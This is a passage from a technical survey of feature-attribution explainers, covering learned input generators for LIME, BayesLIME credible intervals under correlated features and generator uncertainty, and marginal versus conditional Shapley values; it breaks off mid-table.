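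For text, MeLIME does the equivalent of in-painting by replacing one word at a time with a word that has a similar learned representation. In a film review containing "surprisingly refreshing", changing "refreshing" to "dull" lowered the probability of a positive review from 0.71 to 0.47. The method also produced the unnatural phrase "elegant technology for wonderful masses", which the classifier scored at 0.82. *LIME-LLM* (2026) instead has a large language model fill the gaps so that the sentences stay fluent. It reports more stable and plausible explanations than with random masking or unconstrained rewriting.

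These generators differ in what they need and in how the user sets the neighbourhood:

| Input generator | What it needs | What sets the size of the neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimate | Training data with few features | Radius $r$ and bandwidth $h$ |
| The same after principal components | Training data with roughly linear relations | Radius and bandwidth in the reduced space |
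| Variational autoencoder | Enough data to train two networks | Largest step $r$ in each latent variable |
| Normalising flow | Enough data to train the flow, or a pretrained one | Mean and spread of the mixing share $\lambda$ |
| Diffusion model | Enough data to train the denoising network | Noise setting $\eta$ and number of steps |
| In-painting | A model trained on similar images | Share of masked regions |

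Learned generators all need data similar to the data the black box was built for, whereas LIME avoids this requirement by choosing at random which features to remove. Someone who can only query a company's model may not have such data. A pretrained generator can be used without it, but its outputs reflect its own training set, which may differ from the black box's. For example, LaMa was trained on pictures of places and celebrity faces, while the network that Lindl and colleagues explained was trained on ImageNet.

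One way to check for this dependence is to repeat the analysis with a different generator. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) compares how people and AI models describe scenes by removing objects from them. It repeated its analysis with a second in-painter of a different type, and the main results held.

Knab and colleagues list further LIME variants with learned generators, including GMM-LIME, which draws from a mixture of bell curves; ALIME, which uses an autoencoder; and SEGAL, which is for time series. They found public code for only about half of the variants they surveyed, and many papers compare a new method only with standard LIME. As a result, there is little evidence on how the generators compare with one another.

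### When MeLIME stops sampling

MeLIME draws its perturbed inputs in batches of $b$. After each batch, it refits the surrogate to everything drawn so far and calculates the average change in the importances:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\bigl|\phi_i^{\text{new}} - \phi_i^{\text{old}}\bigr|$$

It stops once $\delta$ is below a tolerance and the surrogate's fitting error has settled. (The paper's pseudocode reverses the inequalities.) The rule is easy to apply and adapts the number of queries to the problem, but a small change between batches does not provide an interval for the target value.

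The simplest case, an importance that is just an average over the perturbed inputs, shows the difference. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of a single term in that average. After $k$ batches, the typical sizes are

$$\text{remaining error: } \frac{\tau}{\sqrt{bk}}, \qquad\quad \text{last change: } \frac{\tau}{\sqrt{bk(k-1)}}$$

After $k$ batches, the remaining error is therefore typically $\sqrt{k-1}$ times as large as the last change, or three times as large after ten batches and seven times after fifty. If the change at the fiftieth batch is typically about 0.01, the importance may easily be off by 0.07. Regression coefficients behave much the same way in large samples.

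An unusually small change doesn't mean the estimate is unusually good, because the last change is uncorrelated with the remaining error. The program checks after every batch and stops the first time the rule is met, so it will sometimes stop because a change happened to be small. A credible interval or a bootstrap avoids these problems by estimating $\tau$ from the scatter of the individual answers, which isn't used in $\delta$. Such an interval could be computed from MeLIME's draws, but MeLIME's explanations don't include one.

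### POMELO and the colour of celebrities' hair

Ademi and colleagues presented POMELO in July 2025. It changes the whole image because random masks rarely cover a large feature completely. If hair takes up ten regions and each region has a 50% chance of being masked, only one draw in 1,024 will mask all ten on average. A flow or a diffusion model can change the colour of all the hair at once.

LIME's on/off switches no longer work when every region changes a little. POMELO replaces them with a similarity between 0 and 1 for each region $s_i$:

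$$r_i = 1 - \frac{D\bigl(x[s_i],\,\tilde x[s_i]\bigr)}{\max_v D\bigl(x[s_i],\,v\bigr)}$$

$D$ is the sum of the absolute pixel differences between the original $x$ and the perturbed image $\tilde x$, and the denominator is the largest sum that any pixel values $v$ could produce. A region of uniform brightness 0.8 that darkens to 0.6 gets a similarity of $1 - 0.2/0.8 = 0.75$. The program then fits a weighted linear surrogate on these similarities, as LIME does on its switches.

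A coefficient now measures how much the output rises as a region becomes more like the original. It does not indicate the direction of the change, because brightening the same region to 1.0 also gives a similarity of 0.75. Its size is not comparable with that of a LIME coefficient, because it covers the full step in similarity from 0 to 1, and realistic changes may never bring the similarity near 0.

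Features that change together are harder to tell apart. Ademi and colleagues note that if every blond celebrity had blue eyes, the generator would change hair and eyes together, and the explanation would highlight both. They consider this useful for finding accidental patterns in the training data. But highlighted eyes would not show that the black box uses eye colour, because the same explanation could arise if it used only the hair. Such correlations also affect the credible intervals.

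The tests used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and a network that classified hair as blond, black, grey, brown or bald with 91 per cent accuracy. Ademi and colleagues explained the network's outputs for up to 5,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels, using 800 perturbations per image. Their main text gives the number of regions as 65, but their list of settings gives 35. They had no formal rule for the size of the neighbourhood and chose the generators' settings by hand, looking at sample images and balancing variety against closeness to the original.

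To measure realism, they used the Mahalanobis distance, which tells how far an image's internal features in a network trained on CelebA lie from those of the training images, allowing for their normal spread. Higher scores mean less typical images:

| Images | Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|
| Normalising flow | 398 |
| Real portraits not used in training | 413 |
| Diffusion model | 415 |
| In-painting | 418 |
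| Regions filled with their mean colour | 423 |
| Blurred regions | 496 |
| Grey regions | 611 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) | 640 |
| Black regions | 717 |
| Pure noise | 1,388 |

Portraits with black patches score as less typical than pictures that contain no celebrities. The learned generators score close to real portraits, but so does the mean-colour fill, which needs no training. On this dataset, therefore, most of the gain in realism comes from avoiding black and grey patches. The flow's mixing formula pulls images towards the average, so its score below that of real portraits doesn't necessarily mean its images are better.

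Black patches also pushed the hair-colour classifier's predictions towards "black hair", so a patch meant to represent missing information acted as evidence for a class. The diffusion model produced the most varied predictions, while the mean-colour fill did well on either variety or closeness to the original, but not both.

Ademi and colleagues also compared the explanations with hand-drawn outlines of the hair. Explanations made with the learned generators, especially the flow, overlapped with the outlines more than those made with LIME's usual fills. They report better precision (less highlighting outside the hair) in the main text, but similar precision and better recall (more of the hair highlighted) in the appendix. As they acknowledge, overlap measures agreement with people, not with the network, which might rely on something other than hair.

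#### Each fidelity test favours its own fill

Fidelity tests for images often delete the most important pixels first and record how fast the output falls, or add them first to an empty image and record how fast it rises. The tester has to choose a fill for the deleted pixels. Ademi and colleagues tried black, grey, mean colour, blur and in-painting, and each type of perturbation did best in the test that used the matching fill. For example, an explanation built from black patches predicts the effect of black patches well. The researchers are therefore reluctant to draw firm conclusions from these tests, although they argue that in-painting, the fill closest to their own method, is the most suitable.

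A method whose fill matches the test's doesn't always score better. Agarwal and Nguyen's deletion test blanked out pixels, which is closer to LIME's grey patches than to in-painting, yet in-painting scored better on ImageNet (0.117 against 0.136, where lower is better). That result is harder to dismiss than a win for in-painting on a test that also used in-painting.

#### Stability and cost

To test stability, Ademi and colleagues explained each of 80 images five times and measured how far the explanations were from their average. Mean colour was about ten times as stable as most of the other perturbations, and blur about three times. Black patches were the least stable, and the learned generators did about as well as grey patches. Part of the advantage of mean colour and blur may come from the measure itself. A fill that barely alters the image barely alters the output, so the importances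 are small, and so are the distances between explanations unless they are first put on a common scale.

Rankings of the regions, which do not depend on scale, were also less stable with in-painting than with mean colour. Lindl and colleagues explained 100 photographs ten times each and measured the agreement between the rankings, where 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.889 with mean colour, 0.852 with LaMa and 0.723 with DeepFill. They suggest that in-painting is less stable because the content of a masked region depends on which other regions are masked, whereas mean colour is always the same.

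Agarwal and Nguyen had found the opposite, that DeepFill was more consistent than LIME, but their version of LIME used grey patches. Many of those images had a probability near zero whichever region was hidden, so the regression had little variation to fit. The studies' results are mostly compatible if in-painting can make explanations more consistent when it replaces grey patches, but not when it replaces mean colour.

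Realistic inputs also take longer to produce. Generating 1,000 perturbed images took about 5 seconds with the flow and 35 with the diffusion model on a graphics card, compared with about 2 seconds for LIME's simple fills on an ordinary processor. These times exclude queries to the black box. POMELO saves some time when a user divides the same image into regions in several ways, because its perturbed images do not depend on the regions. It can reuse the images and the black box's outputs, and only has to refit the surrogate.

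## What a learned generator does to the intervals

MeLIME and POMELO draw realistic inputs but give no intervals. BayesLIME gives intervals, but its published tests used LIME's usual perturbed inputs. BayesLIME could use realistic inputs without new mathematics, because its formulas accept perturbed inputs from any source. Security is another reason to try this. Slack and colleagues warn that BayesLIME with LIME's sampling is probably as open to manipulation as LIME itself, and Ademi and colleagues note that attackers can exploit LIME's unrealistic inputs.

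### The combined procedure

1. Train an input generator, or take a pretrained one, and fix the size of the neighbourhood.
2. Draw $N$ perturbed inputs independently from it.
3. Query the black box on each of them.
4. Describe each perturbed input by the features of the explanation, such as table columns or POMELO's similarities, in comparable units. Subtract the averages of the features and of the answers, so that the surrogate needs no constant term.
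5. Give every perturbed input a weight of 1.
6. Fit BayesLIME's regression and read off the importances, their intervals and the size of the error.
7. Refit the generator several times, repeat steps 2 to 6 with each version, and add the variation between versions to the uncertainty.

The fifth step departs from LIME because the generator already defines the neighbourhood. Tan, Tian and Li, in *GLIME*, show that any proximity weight can move into the generator. Sampling from

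$$\tilde p(z) = \frac{\pi_x(z)\,p(z)}{\int \pi_x(t)\,p(t)\,dt}$$

with equal weights gives the same target value as sampling from $p$ with weights $\pi_x$, provided the ridge penalty changes to match. For LIME's on/off features, this means leaving each feature on with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$, which is 0.55 at the width $\sigma^2 = 5$ used earlier. Equal weights also stop the ridge penalty from overwhelming the data, which Tan and colleagues identify as a main cause of LIME's instability. POMELO keeps a proximity weight on top of its generator, so its target values depend on both.

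Searches of preprints turn up no direct test of this combination, though one may exist elsewhere. The closest studies each lack a piece of it:

- *Generator without a response model.* *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (2020) includes a variant of LIME that samples in the latent space of a variational autoencoder, but it fits the surrogate by weighted least squares.
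- *Response model without a learned generator.* *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (2022) ran BayesLIME and BayesSHAP from their public code, with 200 perturbed inputs and mostly default settings.
- *Uncertainty that guides the sampling.* BMB-LIME, which Knab and colleagues list in their survey, uses BayLIME's uncertainty to make the perturbed inputs more varied.
- *Intervals without a generator.* *Uncertainty Quantification for Local Model Explanations Without Model Access* (2023) computes bootstrap intervals from a fixed set of inputs and outputs.

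The effects below therefore come from standard statistics and theorems about simpler explainers. The numerical examples are calculated from the formulas, and nobody has checked how large the effects are with real generators.

### The target value moves

Changing the generator changes the quantity that the interval is about. Agarwal and colleagues prove a result that makes this easy to calculate. If the perturbed inputs follow a normal distribution centred on the original input, with any invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and equal weights, the best linear coefficients are

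$$\phi_* = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}\bigl(z, f(z)\bigr) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla f(z)\bigr]$$

The right-hand side is the black box's gradient (its slope along each feature), averaged over the perturbed inputs.

Take a black box with one numerical feature that returns $f(z) = z^3$, and explain its output at zero. The slope is $3z^2$, so its average over a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ is $3\sigma^2$. A spread of 0.5 gives a target value of 0.75, and a spread of 1 gives 3. The slope at zero itself is 0. The centre and shape of the distribution matter too:

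| Input generator | Target value for $z^3$ |
|---|---|
| Normal, centred on 0, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Normal, centred on 0.5, standard deviation 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Uniform, centred on 0, standard deviation 1 | 1.8 |
| Normal, centred on 0, standard deviation 1 | 3 |

The case in the second row could easily occur with a learned generator. MeLIME's kernel density estimate samples around real data points near the input, so if most of those points lie on one side of it, most of the perturbed inputs will too. In the third row, the average slope is still 3, but the coefficient no longer equals it because the theorem assumes a normal distribution.

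With 10,000 queries, BayesLIME's formulas give 0.75 ± 0.01 for the narrower of the two centred normal generators and 3.00 ± 0.05 for the wider one. These intervals are too narrow even for their own targets, because the surrogate's errors are largest at the extreme inputs that influence the slope most. The sandwich formula, which allows for this, gives ± 0.03 and ± 0.13. With either method, the two intervals are far apart, and more queries would widen the gap between them.

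Correlations in the data can also change the target value. Suppose the black box returns $z_1^2 z_2$, both features have a standard deviation of 1, and we explain the output at zero. The slope along the first feature is $2z_1z_2$, which averages to twice the correlation. The first importance is therefore 0 when the features are independent and 1.8 when their correlation is 0.9. The second importance is 1 in both cases. Both values of the first importance describe the black box correctly, because its response to $z_1$ depends on the value of $z_2$.

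None of this matters if the black box is exactly linear. For other black boxes, *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) states the problem in general terms. It shows that eight popular explanation methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, all fit a simple model to the black box and differ in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure error. It also proves a "no free lunch" theorem. However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least $d$, where $d$ is the smallest worst-case error any surrogate of the chosen type could achieve over all possible inputs.

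The proof builds a neighbourhood around an input where the explanation fails, and this neighbourhood may contain nothing a user cares about, so the theorem is not an argument against preferring realistic inputs. It does support Han and colleagues' conclusion that looking for the best explanation is futile until someone specifies the neighbourhood. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) had already made the related point that the location of the samples affects which part of the black box's decision boundary the surrogate approximates.

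Slack and colleagues prove that BayesLIME converges to the "true feature importance scores", but those scores are true only for the generator used. An explanation with intervals should therefore name the generator and its settings, such as MeLIME's radius or POMELO's mixing share. Without this information, a reader cannot tell whether 0.75 and 3 contradict each other.

### Correlated features widen the intervals

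A realistic generator reproduces the correlations in the data, and these make it harder to separate the features' effects. In standard regression theory, with two features of equal variance $v$, equal weights and a weak prior, the variance of one importance is

$$\mathrm{var}(\phi_1) \approx \frac{s^2}{Nv}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation. Statisticians call the last fraction the variance inflation factor. A correlation of 0.9 multiplies the variance by about 5.3 and the width of the interval by 2.3. A correlation of 0.99 multiplies them by about 50 and 7.1, so an interval as narrow as with independent features would take fifty times as many queries.

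The joint effect of the two features, however, becomes easier to estimate. With 400 queries, a typical error of 0.2 and features with a variance of 1, the half-widths of the 95 per cent intervals are:

| Correlation | Each importance | Sum of the two | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.020 | 0.088 |
| 0.99 | 0.139 | 0.020 | 0.277 |

In the earlier table of houses, floor area and number of rooms have a correlation of 0.9. Realistic perturbed houses show clearly how the predicted price changes when both rise together, which is the sum of the two importances. Few of these houses are large with few rooms, so they provide little information about floor area on its own. The wide interval for floor area's importance shows that realistic inputs can hardly separate the two effects.

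Independent noise would give a narrow interval for floor area, but only by querying the black box about kinds of houses that rarely exist. Someone auditing the program's code might want those outputs, but a buyer comparing actual houses probably would not.

With more than two features, pairwise correlations can understate how much the intervals widen. The variance inflation factor for feature $i$ is $1/(1-R_i^2)$, where $R_i^2$ is the share of the feature's variation that the other features predict. If ten regions of hair in a portrait change together, with a correlation of 0.9 between any two, the factor is 9.0, compared with 5.3 for only two such regions, and each interval is three times as wide as it would be if the regions were independent.

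The theory of Chugh and colleagues is consistent with this. Their guarantee requires a number of queries inversely proportional to the coverage rate $\kappa$. For two features with correlation $\rho$, the least covered direction is a rise in one and an equal fall in the other, and $\kappa$ is proportional to $1-\rho$. At a correlation of 0.99, the guarantee requires a hundred times as many queries as with independent features.

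Some generators are designed to avoid this problem. *LIME-LLM* aims to produce fluent text while keeping the features isolated enough for a linear surrogate. This seems feasible for many words, because a sentence often stays fluent when only one word changes. For floor area and number of rooms, generating realistic inputs conflicts with isolating the features, because a generator that varied one feature freely while holding the other fixed would no longer match the data.

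### How the prior divides the credit

When the queries cannot distinguish the effects of two features, the prior determines how importance is divided between them. BayesLIME's ridge penalty is smaller for importances of 0.5 and 0.5 than for 1 and 0, so the prior favours an even split.

Suppose the black box simply returns the first feature and ignores the second. Its correct importances are 1 and 0. With 400 queries and features with a variance of 1, BayesLIME's formulas give:

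| Correlation | Importance of feature 1 | Importance of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.998 ± 0.005 | 0.000 ± 0.005 |
| 0.9 | 0.987 ± 0.011 | 0.012 ± 0.011 |
| 0.99 | 0.899 ± 0.030 | 0.099 ± 0.030 |
| 1 | 0.499 ± 0.049 | 0.499 ± 0.049 |

The intervals exclude the correct values when the correlation is 0.9 or higher. They widen as the correlation rises, but not nearly enough. In the last row, the perturbed inputs contain no information about which feature the black box uses, yet the formulas give each feature half the credit, with narrow intervals.

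This happens because BayesLIME's prior ties the size of the importances to the surrogate's typical error. Here a linear surrogate can fit perfectly, so the estimated error is tiny and the prior concentrates tightly on small importances. With a typical error of 0.5, the first interval at a correlation of 0.99 would be about 0.90 ± 0.31, which contains the correct value. The risk of a misleading interval is therefore greatest when the surrogate fits very well, which is also when a user is most likely to trust it.

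A weaker prior helps if the correlation is imperfect. With a penalty a hundredth as strong, the first importance at a correlation of 0.99 would be 0.999 ± 0.003. At a correlation of 1, weakening the prior changes nothing, because the wider prior and the smaller estimate of the error cancel out. Reporting one importance for the whole group of correlated features is safer. At a correlation of 0.99, the sum of the two importances is 0.999 ± 0.005 under the original prior, which is correct.

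The even split also depends on the features' units. If two features always change together but one varies twice as much, the prior gives that feature twice the coefficient, whichever one the black box uses. This affects POMELO's similarities because some regions change more than others. If all the blond celebrities have blue eyes, the split between hair and eyes would reflect how much each region's pixels vary, and the interval could make that split look like a finding about the classifier.

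Two published experiments varied the strength of the prior, though neither used a learned generator. Slack and colleagues found that strong priors make the intervals poorly calibrated. Chugh and colleagues set the prior precision to the number of features by default. They found that strengthening the prior up to tenfold made explanations more consistent between runs, but at a hundred times the default, consistency fell on three of the four tabular datasets. As with BayLIME, the initial gain in consistency does not show that the explanations credited the right features.

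### A thin region leaves less to fit

Ademi and colleagues mention an extreme case in which the data distribution is almost a line, so a realistic generator can perturb inputs only along that line. A linear surrogate may fit very well there simply because the generator produces no inputs where the surrogate fails.

Consider a black box that returns $z_1 + (z_1 - z_2)^2$, with normal features of variance 1 around zero. The squared term is large when the features disagree and vanishes when they are equal. For any correlation below 1, the best importances are 1 and 0, and a standard calculation gives

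$$R^2 = \frac{1}{1 + 8(1-\rho)^2}$$

The surrogate's R squared is 0.11 when the two features are independent, 0.93 when their correlation is 0.9 and 0.999 when it is 0.99. The importances are the same in all three cases, so the higher R squared does not mean that the surrogate describes the features' effects any better.

The high score is valid for inputs like those the generator produces, but it doesn't measure how accurately the surrogate predicts the effect of changing one feature alone. If $z_1$ rises from 0 to 2 while $z_2$ stays at 0, the surrogate predicts a rise of 2, but the black box's output rises by 6.

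A smaller neighbourhood can also improve one measure of fit and leave another unchanged. For the black box $z^3$, reducing the spread of a normal neighbourhood from 1 to 0.5 leaves R squared at 0.6 but lowers the typical error from 2.45 to 0.31. BayesLIME's density at zero therefore rises eightfold. Ranking generators by that density would favour whichever one makes the smallest changes.

A published illustration may be an extreme case of this problem. Tan and colleagues explained a photograph with 16,384 perturbed images and a kernel width of 0.25. Their version of LIME that moves the weight into the generator picked the same top regions in two runs and had an R squared of 0.99. For ordinary LIME, the top regions had a Jaccard similarity of 0.38 between runs, and the R squared was zero. By their formula, however, the chance of switching off any given region at this width is about 1 in 9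 million. With forty regions, there is a 7 per cent chance that any of the 16,384 images differs from the original. If the experiment followed the printed formula, the surrogate was almost certainly fitted to copies of a single image, which is easy to do perfectly but gives no information about the regions. Their version with normal noise, which does change the image, had a similarity of 0.95 and a more believable R squared of 0.56.

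Han and colleagues recommend testing the surrogate on perturbed inputs held out from the fit, and say that to their knowledge no implementation of LIME does so. But held-out inputs from the same generator lie in the same thin region as the inputs used in the fit, so a second test on inputs from a wider generator would show how far the surrogate's accuracy extends. Tan and colleagues did something similar by measuring fidelity within different distances of the original image. Each sampling method did best at a different distance, which tended to be larger than the spread used to fit the surrogate.

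It also helps to show how much each feature and the black box's output varied across the perturbed inputs. If the generator hardly changed a feature, the estimate of that feature's importance cannot be well supported, however good the overall fit.

### The generator is itself an estimate

BayesLIME's interval treats the generator as fixed. A learned generator depends on a finite training set and usually on random choices during training, so a second version would draw slightly different inputs and have a slightly different target value. Chugh and colleagues do not list generator error among their sources of uncertainty, and their method does not learn a generator.

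One way to include it is to refit the generator, for example on bootstrap samples of the training data, and run the whole procedure each time. *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods* (2023) does something comparable for ordinary explainers, running the explainer many times and taking the standard deviation of each importance. The law of total variance, another piece of standard statistics, then splits the uncertainty in two:

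$$\mathrm{var}(\phi_i) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{var}(\phi_i \mid G)\bigr]}_{\text{within generators}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\phi_i \mid G]\bigr)}_{\text{between generators}}$$

Here $G$ is one fitted version of the generator. The first term is the average posterior variance, and the second is the variance of the target values across versions. If the standard deviation is 0.02 within generators and 0.05 between them, the total standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.02^2 + 0.05^2} = 0.054$. A 95 per cent interval based only on the within-generator standard deviation would be about ± 0.04, but one based on the total is about ± 0.11.

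More queries reduce only the first term. Four times as many would lower the total from 0.054 to 0.051, and even an unlimited number would leave it at 0.05. In this example, collecting more training data for the generator would be a better use of the effort.

Estimating the second term requires subtracting the within-generator variance from the raw variance between refits, because each refit's importances also depend on its own random draw of perturbed inputs. A handful of refits gives only a rough estimate. If the importances from five refits have a standard deviation of 0.05, the 95 per cent interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.03 to 0.14, assuming normal scatter. With twenty refits, it still runs from 0.04 to 0.07.

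Training twenty diffusion models takes far more compute than refitting a kernel density estimate twenty times. Users of a large pretrained generator may have only one version. Ademi and colleagues, for instance, used a normalising flow that another group had trained. Such users can still repeat the analysis with a different generator, as suggested earlier, but two generators are too few to estimate a variance.

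Refits can also give similar results because they share the same error. For example, on the spiral that Botari and colleagues used to test MeLIME, a generator based on one principal component would place its points along a straight line, whichever training data the bootstrap drew. Every refit would miss the curve, and the variance between them would measure only how much the line's position changes.

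The training data can cause the same problem. Suppose the feature in the $z^3$ example has a standard deviation of 1 among a bank's current customers but 0.5 in the old customer file used to train the generator. With 1,000 customers in the file, bootstrap refits would give target values of about 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.03, while the target value for current customers is 3. The refits cannot reveal this gap because every bootstrap sample comes from the same file. Comparing the generator's inputs with recent customers would reveal it.

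## Shapley values when missing features are generated

Most black boxes accept only complete inputs. A program that predicts house prices from eight columns cannot run on three of them, but computing a Shapley value requires its average output when only those three are known. The explainer therefore fills in the other five many times and averages the program's outputs. This average is the payoff $v(S)$ in the Shapley formula, and it depends on the generator used to fill in the missing values. Researchers disagree mainly about whether the generated values should depend on the known features.

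### Marginal and conditional averages

Let $x_S$ be the known values, $\bar S$ the set of missing features and $X$ a random row of the data. The two candidates for the average are

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

The marginal method keeps the known values and takes the missing ones from a random row. The conditional method takes them only from rows that share the known values. If we know only that a house has a floor area of 250 square metres, the marginal method will sometimes give it one room, like a studio flat, while the conditional method gives it a number of rooms that occurs in houses of that size.

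Popular SHAP software, with the exception of the package *shapr*, uses the marginal method, which needs only a sample of real rows, called the background. The conditional method can look up matching rows when there are a few on/off features. But hardly any two rows match exactly when features are continuous, so the method then needs a model of the missing features given the known ones. That model has to work for every subset of known features, and there are 256 subsets with just eight features.

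### A copied feature

Suppose a black box takes two features, returns the first and ignores the second. In the data, the two features are always equal, and both average 0. We explain the output for an input where both are 1.

| Known features | Marginal average | Conditional average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The averages differ only in the third row. The marginal method fills in feature 1 from random rows, so the output averages 0. Under the conditional method, feature 1 has to equal its copy, so the output is always 1.

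With two features, a Shapley value averages what a feature adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second:

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{2\}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\})\bigr]$$

This is 0 for the marginal method, so feature 1 gets all the credit, which is 1. It is ½ for the conditional method, so feature 1 gets the other ½.

An imperfect copy gets less. If both features are normally distributed with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, the conditional average given only feature 2 is $\rho$, so the copy gets $\rho/2$, which is 0.45 when $\rho = 0.9$.

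BayesLIME also split the credit evenly between a feature and its exact copy, but it did so because of the ridge penalty. At a correlation of 0.9, more queries would bring BayesLIME's importance for the unused feature down to zero, but the conditional Shapley value would stay at 0.45 because that is its target value.

### Fidelity to the model or to the data

People who want to know how the model uses its inputs will find conditional Shapley values odd. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) object in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* that two correlated features can get similar credit even if the model depends on only one of them. Marginal Shapley values, by contrast, are always zero for a feature that the model ignores.

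They also repeat a causal argument from Janzing and co-authors. An explainer sets a program's inputs, and setting one leaves the others unchanged. For example, typing a larger floor area into the price program does not add rooms to the row. The marginal average therefore measures the effect of intervening on the program's inputs. A loan applicant who learns that the copied feature received half the credit might try to change it, but changing it alone would achieve nothing.

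The opposing case adds a second program to the same example, one that returns feature 2 and ignores feature 1. The two programs give identical outputs on every row that can occur, and their conditional explanations are the same, yet their marginal explanations are opposites.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, show how marginal Shapley values can hide discrimination. They trained a neural network on US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further with a penalty on any change in output when only the recorded sex changed. The new network agreed with the old one on more than 98.5 per cent of the data and was just as accurate. The marginal importance of sex fell to zero, while the conditional values were similar for both networks. The zero correctly describes the new network's use of the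 sex column, but an auditor would be wrong to read it as evidence of equal treatment, because the other columns carry much of the same information.

The marginal method also queries the black box on inputs unlike any it was trained on. Frye and colleagues built an outlier detector for points with 20 noisy readings of one hidden on/off quantity. In an outlier, the first five readings point to the opposite value from the other fifteen, so a correct explanation ranks those five highest. The marginal explanations failed this test in a quarter of cases with very little noise and in two thirds of cases at the highest noise level. The conditional ones failed far less often. To explain an outlier, the marginal method mixes values from two rows, which produces contradictory readings that are themselves outliers. The example favours the conditional method, because the detector is designed to detect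 broken correlations and Frye and colleagues knew the exact conditional distributions.

A further argument for conditional Shapley values applies to users who care more about the outcome than the program. If a black box predicts as well as the data allow, its average prediction given the known features $x_S$ is the probability of the outcome given $x_S$. A feature's Shapley value then measures how informative the feature is about the outcome. This was tested by training a random forest to predict LSD use from the use of ten other drugs, then training a separate forest for each of the 1,024 subsets of those drugs. The accuracy gained by adding each drug in the retrained forests agreed with the conditional Shapley values for the first forest.

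Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise, ManifoldShap, which draws the missing values independently, as the marginal method does, but averages only over combinations inside a region where real data occur. This keeps the model's odd behaviour outside that region from affecting the explanation. It is less effective at keeping credit from the copied feature. If the region is a narrow band around the line where both features are equal, only fill-ins close to the known value remain, and by the ManifoldShap formula the copy again gets about half the credit. A wider region moves the copy's share towards zero.

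A user can't choose between the marginal and conditional methods by comparing their intervals. With enough fill-ins, both methods give the copy a narrow interval, around 0 for the marginal method and around 0.5 for the conditional method, and each interval is correct for the value its method estimates. The user first has to decide whether to ask how the program uses its inputs or what information those inputs carry.

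### Learning the conditional average

Frye and colleagues developed two ways to estimate conditional averages when looking up matching rows is impossible. The first adds a third network to the encoder $q(u \mid x)$ and decoder $p(x \mid u)$ of a variational autoencoder, where $x$ is a complete row and $u$ its latent variables. This masked encoder, $r(u \mid x_S)$, gets only the known features, with −1 in place of each missing one, and has to produce nearly the same distribution over $u$ as the full encoder. Training maximises

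$$\mathbb{E}_{q(u\mid x)}\bigl[\log p(x \mid u)\bigr] - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(u \mid x)\,\|\,r(u \mid x_S)\bigr) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(u \mid x)\,\|\,p(u)\bigr)$$

where KL measures how far apart two distributions are. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the masked encoder for departing from the full one, and the third keeps the latent variables close to a standard distribution $p(u)$, with a strength $\beta$ that the user sets. To estimate $v(S)$, the program feeds the known features to the masked encoder, draws latent variables, decodes them into complete rows, and averages the black box's outputs on those rows.

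The second method skips the generator. It trains a network $g$ to predict the black box's output from the known features alone, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(x) - g(x_S))^2\bigr]$$

over real rows and random subsets. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is the conditional average, so a well-trained $g$ returns $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$ directly. This method queries the black box only on real rows. It needs a new $g$ for every black box, whereas one autoencoder serves all the models trained on the same data. Taufiq and colleagues add that $g$ is even harder to train than the black box itself.

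The same squared error can score any estimate of $v(S)$. Its minimum is above zero, because the known features do not fully determine the output. Frye and colleagues report these test errors, with standard deviations over ten retrainings:

| Dataset | Marginal fill-ins | Autoencoder | Direct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 ± 0.0007 | 0.0441 ± 0.0002 |
| Abalone (shellfish measurements) | 0.0647 | 0.0293 ± 0.0009 | 0.0200 ± 0.0001 |
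| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 ± 0.0006 | 0.0250 ± 0.0001 |
| MNIST digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 ± 0.0005 | 0.0121 ± 0.0001 |

Direct prediction was the most accurate on every dataset. It also needed about a tenth as many model evaluations to reach the same sampling error.

For the drug data, the minimum is known to be 0.0436. The excess over it is the average squared distance from the true conditional average, so its square root gives a typical error in $v(S)$. In units of probability, that error is about 0.02 for direct prediction and 0.10 for the autoencoder. The marginal averages differ from the conditional ones by about 0.14, so using the autoencoder instead of marginal averages reduced the error by less than a third. Some of the autoencoder's remaining error may come from using a finite number of fill-ins.

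The standard deviation over the autoencoder's retrainings, 0.0007, is small compared with its excess of 0.0100, so all ten versions must have been inaccurate by similar amounts. A user who took the small spread as a measure of accuracy would be badly misled.

### Where the errors come from

Once the user has chosen a method, three things can separate the computed importance from its target value. The program may sample only some of the feature subsets, it averages over a finite number of fill-ins, and its model of the missing features may be wrong. Slack and colleagues designed BayesSHAP's interval to reflect the finite number of perturbed inputs, which covers only part of this:

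| Source of error | BayesSHAP's interval | Scatter between repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
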